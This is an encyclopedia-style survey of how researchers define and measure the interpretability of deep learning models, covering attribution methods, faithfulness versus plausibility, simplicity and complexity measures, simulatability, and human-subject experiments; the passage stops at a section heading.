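# Defining and Measuring the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models

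## Models, explanations and the ways to evaluate them

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model. The term is used mostly for deep neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "wolf", through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic by adjusting them over many examples until most of the outputs are right. A network can reach high accuracy by relying on patterns that don't hold in new data, so researchers have developed many methods for finding out what a network relies on. They have not agreed on what makes one model more interpretable than another, or on how to measure interpretability.

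Being able to read every constant, or weight, in a network helps very little in understanding it. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and carries out about 10 billion operations to label one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Printing all of them would give a complete explanation, as they point out, but no person could take it in. They therefore treat explanation as a trade-off between how complete it is and how easily a reader can follow it.

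Deep networks are hard to interpret partly because they are large and partly because they are nonlinear. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a feature counts in the same way for every input and a person can understand the model by reading the weights. In a deep network, a feature's importance can change from one input to the next. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. The wheelhouse matters most in one picture, and the sails or the bow in another. Averaged over all the ships, the most important region is the centre of the image, which is accurate but not very informative.

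### Forms of explanation

A deliberately bad classifier is a convenient example because its makers know what is wrong with it. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier used features that Google's Inception, a deep network, had computed from the pictures. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. An explanation should show why it labels a husky in the snow "wolf".

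For a network *F* and an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in which *aᵢ* is the contribution of *xᵢ* to the output *F*(*x*), relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. If the input is a photograph, the list can be drawn over it as a heatmap. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, computes attributions by perturbation, that is, by changing the input and recording how the output changes. It divides the photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficient of each patch is its attribution.

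Other methods give different numbers, and sometimes there is no fact about which are right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Their method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value, a method from the economics of cost-sharing, splits the credit evenly. They call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

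Dropping LIME's numbers and keeping only the patches that count most gives a rationale, in this case some patches of snow. Ribeiro and colleagues displayed image explanations this way, with the rest of the picture greyed out.

The model's answer for the same husky could be explained in several other ways, most of which *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) catalogues. An explanation by example would show the training photographs that most influenced the answer, presumably wolves in snow. A counterfactual would show the smallest change to the photograph that would change the answer, perhaps putting the same dog on grass. A rule would read "if there is snow, then wolf". A textual explanation would give the reason in a sentence, written by the model itself or by a second model trained for the purpose.

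Textual explanations need particular care. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones with no guarantee that they describe the model. For the husky, it might well mention the ears, whether or not the model used them. Text has nonetheless become a main form of explanation for language models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) studies free-text explanations, chain-of-thought (the steps a model writes out before its answer) and the older practice of highlighting words in the input.

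### One output or the whole model, built in or added afterwards

The rule about snow describes the classifier's behaviour on any photograph, while the highlighted patches concern a single one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these global and local understanding. An astronomer who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation in general needs the global kind, while a rejected loan applicant who wants the reasons for one decision needs the local kind. Combining local explanations does not automatically give a global one, because a feature can matter near one input and hardly at all elsewhere. Even so, researchers usually seek a global understanding of deep networks by collecting many local explanations and summarising them. By sorting heatmaps into clusters, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a deep network was recognising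 aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, a flaw they had missed when they looked through the heatmaps by eye.

Some models need no separate explanation. According to Li and colleagues, few people dispute that a person can understand a short list of rules, a shallow decision tree or a linear model with few features just by reading it, though nobody can follow a list with too many rules. Most deep networks need a separate method to produce explanations after training, which researchers call post hoc explanations. Some networks include a component that is supposed to show their reasoning as they run, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that it does. For example, researchers regarded attention weights, which control how much each part of the input feeds into the next step, as inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect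 how the model reaches its output.

The vocabulary splits along the same line, though not consistently. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models designed to be understood and "explainable" for black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Gilpin and colleagues hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that other authors think interpretability comes first and makes explanation possible. Jacovi and Goldberg use the words as synonyms, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes them but then uses them interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* and also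 found no consensus. The word in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to what its authors measured, and definitions of interpretability itself also conflict.

### What a score is a score of

A score can evaluate an explanation, the method that produced it, or the model, and much confusion comes from mixing up the three. In the husky case, a researcher could score one explanation by checking how much of its heatmap falls on the snow. Repeating this check over hundreds of photographs and several classifiers would give a score for LIME, the method, but neither score would measure how interpretable a classifier is.

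Li and colleagues call a method trustworthy if it properly reveals the model's rationale, but they treat interpretability as a property of the model alone. They borrow Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and insert "of the model" after "ability". The original wording would also allow a method to do the explaining.

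An explanation and the method that produces it are harder to separate in practice. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that most metrics can evaluate a method only through the explanations it produces. A method's score is therefore usually an average over particular models and inputs, and a method with a good average can still give a bad explanation to an individual patient or loan applicant.

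Li and colleagues' scheme scores the model last, because doing so requires a trustworthy explanation method. One of the tests they list, the Pointing Game, measures how often the explanation lands on the object that people have marked in the picture. The husky classifier would do badly on this test, since its explanations land on the background. Yet it is easier to understand than most image classifiers. After Ribeiro and colleagues showed its explanations to 27 graduate students, 25 of them named snow as something it might be using. Overlap with human markings seems to measure whether a model works the way people would, but people can also understand models that work differently.

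### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a classifier correctly labels a picture "horse" but the heatmap puts nearly all its weight on the bottom left corner, either the model relies on an irrelevant feature or the explanation method misrepresents a sound model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, because the model and the method may both be sound or both be faulty.

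Lapuschkin and colleagues found this same heatmap, and in their case the fault was in the model. Their classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep network. It was trained on a standard collection of 9,963 images, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. Removing the tag sharply weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained on the same images.

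In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce heatmaps that do not reliably reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. Heatmaps from plain gradients, which measure how much the output would shift with a tiny change in each pixel, did change. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions no longer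 matched the original.

The case against guided backpropagation has since weakened. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the checks on tasks designed to remove confounding factors, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients pass. A heatmap should still depend on the model, but which methods violate this principle depends partly on the test.

Plain gradients can assign zero attribution to an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-input network *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is the attribution to *x*.

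Large networks can't be checked by hand in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no experiment that would distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering the input, since a network may respond oddly to any picture unlike those it has seen. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) goes further and claims that when a heatmap is wrong, it is impossible to tell whether the model or the method is at fault. That seems right if the heatmap is the only evidence, but the Ferrari example suggests that a well-chosen intervention can help tell them apart. An unnatural picture might lower any score, but it is hard to see why it would produce "horse" in particular unless the classifier had associated the tag with horses.

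Each explanation in these cases has only one of two qualities, faithfulness or plausibility. Faithfulness, also called fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or would have said themselves. The heatmap that highlighted the source tag was faithful but implausible. An edge-like outline of a bird that remains after the network loses all its trained weights is plausible but, at least for that network, unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge relying on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

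### Three levels of evaluation

If people cannot see faithfulness, it matters who or what does the evaluating. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts perform the real task, for instance by making medical diagnoses with and without the explanations. This directly tests how well the system serves its purpose, but it also requires the most expert time and careful design. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanations compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.

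Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks, which makes participants cheaper and easier to find but makes the test less like the real task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. The husky experiment roughly fits this category, though its students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice with no comparison group, and the classifier had one glaring fault.

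Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality, without human participants. The formula might count the features in an explanation or measure its faithfulness. Once coded, it can be run on thousands of explanations for little more than computing time, and it needs no approval from an ethics board. However, the formula may not reflect anything people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or measure being used.

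Only a minority of papers on explainable AI test explanations with people, though the exact share is uncertain. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had done so. They searched only titles and abstracts for human studies, so they must have missed some. Nauta and colleagues, whom they cite, surveyed 300 conference papers and put the share at one in five.

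More experiments with people would not settle every question, because people's success at a task is no evidence that the explanations they used are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflected the model's reasoning. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

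### Ways of combining studies

A systematic review finds studies through a stated search and selects them by stated rules. For example, the systematic review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. A meta-survey reviews other surveys, like the "survey of surveys" by Schwalbe and Finzel that Zhong draws on for a taxonomy of methods. A meta-analysis statistically combines the effects measured in several studies into one estimate, so the studies must have measured comparable things. Many overviews in the field fit none of these types. Zhong's, for example, is a narrative review, with papers chosen for their relevance to the argument, and Zhong accepts that such a selection cannot show how common anything is.

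## The view that interpretability is simplicity of the model

On one view, a model is interpretable to the degree that its structure is small and regular enough for a person to follow. A list of three rules is then more interpretable than a list of thirty, and both are more interpretable than a deep network such as ResNet. This view is attractive because it doesn't require choosing an explanation method. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, but anyone who counts the rules in a list will get the same number. The model also serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful to the model.

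### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, so any explanation that is still needed alongside it must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation can also match most of the predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of those predictions, and a defendant might then hear that the first model predicted an arrest because of race, even though it never used race.

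Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as deep networks. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

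Simplicity can also be part of the training goal. Rudin proposes choosing the model *f* that minimises

(share of training examples that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*),

where the size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the training error by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS solved a version of this problem for data from Broward County, Florida, and produced three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. However, Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and that, judging by its documentation, people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison suggests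 that most of the 130 inputs were unnecessary, but not that three rules can match a deep network.

Rudin expects simple models to exist in other fields because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If this collection, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular problem has a simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computation. Rudin also doesn't equate interpretability with simplicity in every domain. Using few features helps with tabular data, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but it makes no sense for the pixels of an image.

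### Counting parts, operations and interactions

Simplicity is usually measured by size. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) gives as examples the number of rules, the depth of a tree and the number of non-zero coefficients. None of these can compare a tree with a network. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts the operations a model performs to compute one output. This count depends on the input as well as the model. In the paper's example, an input that reaches a leaf at depth 5 of a decision tree takes 17 operations, and one that reaches depth 10 of the same tree takes 32.

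Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) instead measure how far a model's function splits into simple parts, using the number of features, the complexity of the main effects and the strength of the interactions. A main effect is what a feature contributes on its own, and an interaction is what several features contribute only jointly. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the example *x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, in which *x*₁ has only a main effect, *x*₂ and *x*₄ have only interactions, and *x*₃ has both. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines interaction strength as the fraction of the variance in the output that main effects cannot explain. When this fraction is 0, a person can read the effect of each feature separately.

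A very small example shows that these measures can disagree. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A decision tree checks *x*₁, then *x*₂, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units computes

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + *v* · ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

With *v* = −2, the network gives the same outputs as the tree. With *v* = −1, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

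Slack and colleagues' figures are consistent with three operations per question and two at the leaf, which gives 8 for this tree. In the network, each of the two hidden units needs two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with zero, and the output needs two multiplications and two additions, for a total of 14. For "exactly one", fixing either input leaves the average output at ½, so there are no main effects and the interaction strength is 1. For "at least one", the variance is 3/16 and each main effect accounts for 1/16. The remaining 1/16 is a third of the variance, so the interaction strength is 1/3.

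| Model | Outputs 1 when | Operations | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | exactly one input is 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Network, *v* = −2 | exactly one input is 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Network, *v* = −1 | at least one input is 1 | 14 | 1/3 |

The tree is simpler than the second network by operation count but more complex by interaction strength. Operation count depends on how the calculation is written, while interaction strength depends only on how inputs map to outputs. The tree is therefore better for working out the output by hand, and the second network for describing the effect of each input separately. Under the simplicity view, we don't have to choose an explanation method, but we still have to choose a measure of simplicity.

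Interaction strength also depends on the data. If the two inputs were never both 1, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂, which has no interaction, would match the tree on every input that occurs. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes marginal decompositions of a function, which ignore dependencies between features, from conditional ones, which take them into account.

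All these scores measure the simplicity of a model, whereas Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, measure the simplicity of an attribution. They count how many of its top features one must hold fixed to keep the output nearly unchanged. A very large network can score well on this measure for a particular input.

### The difficulty of answering "why" questions

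Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's outputs. They imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of features, such as length and font size, that guarantees rejection whatever the other features are. The author might also ask how many papers that share certain features the model would accept. For a given question, they consider one class of models more interpretable than another if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second.

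| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Fewest features that settle the output | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of accepted inputs that share given features | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A polynomial-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete problems have no such algorithm if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Researchers believe the other two classes are harder still. For a linear classifier, the smallest input change that alters the output is easy to find. An algorithm can rank the features by how strongly they support the current output and flip them in that order until the output changes. A network can compute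 any logical formula, so questions about networks include problems already known to be hard.

These results support the common opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, although linear models do no better than networks on exact counting. The results do not settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable. Even for a decision tree, finding the shortest sufficient reason for an output can be hard.

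The results also concern the worst case in a class as models grow, so they don't rank individual models. For example, questions about the two-input network above are easy to answer because its whole behaviour fits in a four-row table. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single outputs to whole models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to combinations of models.

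### Definitions from insurance and physics

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, want each field to list its own requirements and to call a model interpretable only if it meets them all. For insurance pricing, they require an exact description of each feature's effect, a clear description of the interactions, a ranking of features by importance, and sparsity, meaning that only important features enter the model. They add two requirements they call practical. Prices should change smoothly and in the expected direction, so that a worse claims record generally raises the premium.

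Their own model meets the list even though it consists of neural networks. It gives each selected feature, and each selected pair of features, its own small network and adds up the outputs. An actuary can plot each part as a curve or a heatmap, and nobody needs to understand the individual weights. The model leaves out larger groups of features because their effects are hard to plot. Such a model might do badly on a count of weights, but it keeps interactions simple, which is closer to what Molnar and colleagues measure. However, a model either meets the list or doesn't, so the list cannot rank two models that both meet it. The list also leaves room for judgement, since the modeller decides how many features and pairs to keep.

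*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability by a model's structure and uses "explainability" for the model's scientific meaning. It compares interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. It ranks Newton's law of gravity, which has one constant, near the top and simple decision trees lower, and it calls deep networks "barely interpretable".

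No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and Gambhir and colleagues admit that their ranking is subjective. One of their comparisons also suggests that a short description is not enough to make a model interpretable. They liken a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could work out in principle but not in practice. Such a generator can be written in a few lines of code.

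They also see a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, which is the range of functions a model can fit. This is consistent with Rudin, because a rule list can fit fewer functions than a deep network and still be as accurate on a dataset that needs only a simple function.

### Experiments with people

If these measures capture how easy a model is to follow, people should do better with models that score as simpler. Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants to work out the outputs of a small decision tree, a logistic regression and a network with three hidden units, and then to say what each model would output after a small change to the input. Among the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried, 77% got the tree's output right, 64% the logistic regression's and 60% the network's. After the change, the figures were 77%, 62% and 54%. The network's 54%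 was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only with the decision trees. The logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operation counts that did not overlap, so the effect of the count is hard to separate from that of the model type. Participants also worked from a flow chart for the tree and arithmetic worksheets for the other two models, which may explain part of the tree's advantage.

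The choice of what to count when measuring simplicity makes a large difference. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Each extra line added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Naming a recurring concept separately shortens the individual rules, but it slowed people by 8 to 13 seconds compared with leaving the concept inside the rules. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

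Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simplicity also helps people make decisions. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, with 1,250 people, the model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The model made the same predictions in every group. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at predicting its output, an ability that some researchers treat as the definition of interpretability. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, worse even than those who saw none.

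People did not follow the simple, transparent model's predictions more closely than those of the eight-feature black box, although following the predictions would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate. Seeing the coefficients also made it harder for people to correct one serious error. The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, this gives $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this figure than people who did not, and a second experiment with lower prices had the same result. The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates first, or in the fourth when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

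A defender of simplicity could answer that people understood the two-feature model but overlooked an unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's coefficients to work out which apartments it would overprice. Simplicity seems to help people who are looking for a model's flaws, but these lay participants were busy estimating prices and needed a prompt to notice one.

### Networks with billions of weights

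Most of these measures are of little use for comparing very large networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, and ResNet needs about 10 billion. A network a tenth of that size would score ten times better but still be impossible to follow by hand. The complexity classes in the table don't separate large networks from small ones either, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. With a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 when the task is to find the smallest change to an input that changes the output, but only for weights of limited precision and under another unproved assumption. Interaction strength is hard to apply to photographs, because a single pixel means little, and *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization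 in Machine Learning* notes that attempts to quantify interpretability have focused mainly on tabular data.

People who hold this view can reply that a very low score is correct for such a network, and that the remedy is to build a different one. Rudin's example for images is a network with an added layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network identifies the bird using a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the computation. It is about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. But the added layer computes the similarities from the output of the many layers below it, which are no simpler than before.

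A simple alternative is harder to imagine for language. Gambhir and colleagues consider highly expressive networks ideal for it because its structure is complex and unknown. If they are right, large language models will stay near the bottom of the scale, and research into how these models work can raise their score only by finding a much shorter description of what they compute.

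## The view that interpretability is how well a person can predict the model

On this view, a person understands a model to the extent that they can predict what it will do. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The paper is about summarising data with typical examples and with examples that the typical ones represent badly, but its definition applies to any model. Researchers call this kind of predictability simulatability. Simplicity may make a model more interpretable in this sense, but a huge network that people can predict is still more interpretable than a short list of rules that they can't. Interpretability measured this way also depends on who is predicting, unlike a count of the model's rules.

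### The definition as a square

A model and a person describe the same input in different terms, so comparing them requires a translation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that receives two numbers about a picture of a 0 or a 1. The first number is 1 if the digit is a one, and the second is 1 if the digit is red. For the input (0, 0) the model returns 1, which translates as "even". A person could instead translate the input first, as "not a one, not red", and work out that the digit must be zero and therefore even.

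These two routes form a square. The model's input is at the top left and its output at the top right, with the same input and output in the person's terms below them. The top edge is the model *m*, the bottom edge is the person's reasoning *h*, and both sides are the translation *τ*. The model is interpretable to that person if going right and then down gives the same result as going down and then right:

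*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. In principle every function meets it for some possible user, so it is incomplete to call a model interpretable without saying to whom. The translation must also preserve distinctions. If both values of the first number translated as "is a one", the person could not tell the digits apart and the two routes would give different answers.

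The model is completely interpretable to the user if the equation holds for every input, and partially interpretable if it holds for only some. This is why Barbiero and colleagues describe interpretability as a spectrum. The obvious measure of degree is the share of inputs on which the two routes agree, but that share depends on how much weight each input is given.

Suppose a bank's model uses four yes-or-no facts to decide on loans, so it has 16 possible inputs. It approves an application only if the applicant has a steady income, has never defaulted and wants a small loan. The fourth fact, whether the applicant is already a customer, makes no difference. A loan officer thinks that a steady income and no defaults are enough. The officer's rule matches the model on 14 of the 16 inputs, or 87.5%. The two exceptions are applicants, one an existing customer and one new, who have a steady income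 and no defaults but want a large loan. If these two cases make up 40% of real applications, the officer correctly predicts only 60% of the model's decisions.

Someone who knows only the model's most common answer could do better. If the model outputs "no" for 90% of real applications, a person who always guesses "no" scores 90%.

| Predictor | Every input counts equally | Inputs count as often as they occur |
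|---|---|---|
| The officer's rule | 87.5% | 60% |
| Always "no" | 87.5% | 90% |

Measuring how interpretable a model is in this sense therefore requires a stated input distribution and a baseline, and the equation includes neither. Outside toy examples, it also requires sampling the inputs, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs. For example, a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

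### Whether prediction is enough

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call the ability to predict a model "essential (but not enough)". They give three reasons. There are too many inputs to check, some translations distort meanings, and a user who matches the outputs may still not understand how the model behaves internally. They keep inference equivariance and add a condition to deal with each problem:

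- Information invariance requires the model to reduce its input to far fewer variables without losing anything relevant to the output, which leaves fewer cases to check.
- Concept-closure invariance requires those variables to mean the same to the model as to the user, so that "black" covers the same objects for both.
- Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about, such as weighted sums.

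Their example of structural invariance is a model that tends to answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can adjust only two weights and an offset, so they can match the model on at most three of the four input combinations. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) can match all four, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

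However, the student's problem is a failure to predict, so the example doesn't show that someone could predict perfectly and still not understand. A defender of the original definition could say that a person who can predict the output for every input has nothing left to learn about the model's behaviour, and that the difficulty of checking this is a problem of evidence, not definition. The two sides disagree over whether understanding a model includes knowing how it computes its outputs. If it does, structural invariance brings back part of the simplicity view, with the limit on complexity set by the user.

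Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four conditions are sufficient. They answer Murphy's claim that no universal mathematical definition is possible by having three of the conditions refer to a particular user. The conditions are strict. Attributions over raw inputs fail information invariance, and a model that feeds human concepts into an unrestricted deep network fails structural invariance.

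A sequel, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), starts from three premises: the concepts have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user, the output depends only on those concepts, and the model combines them only in ways the user can handle. Predicting the output, previously a separate condition, is now one of several things a user may want to do, along with controlling and debugging the model.

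Each premise leads to a constraint that is also a metric. To check that the output depends only on the concepts, they compare the directions in which a small change to the input affects the output with those in which it affects the concepts. With one output and one concept, the score is the squared sine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. For a user who can reason only about straight lines, the model's value at a concept score *c* must equal the average of its values at *c* − *δ* and *c* + *δ*. The function *c*² fails because that average exceeds *c*² by *δ*².

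Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on this theory perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. If so, meeting the constraints need not reduce accuracy. Finding out whether people can predict these models any better still requires an experiment.

### Experiments with people

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how much explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In a forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

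Their design rules out several ways to succeed without understanding the model. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted probability, so in the forward test participants studied explanations of one set of inputs and made predictions about another. The same participants first made predictions without explanations, as a baseline. The model was right on half of the inputs, so knowing the true answer did not help. Participants also had to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method that covers only a few easy cases could look good.

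The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which lists conditions that almost guarantee the output, and a prototype network, which resembles Rudin's bird classifier and shows the known case closest to the input. A fourth method showed a series of edits that would flip the output, and a composite combined all four. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations, first by type of data and then by type of test.

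| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The experiment suggests that these methods don't help people a great deal, but its margins of error are wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points, so it could easily have missed moderate benefits.

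In one example where the explanation failed, the model rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review had "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the output flipped. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so it gave people no way to tell what the model would output. People also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

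### Predicting language models from what they write

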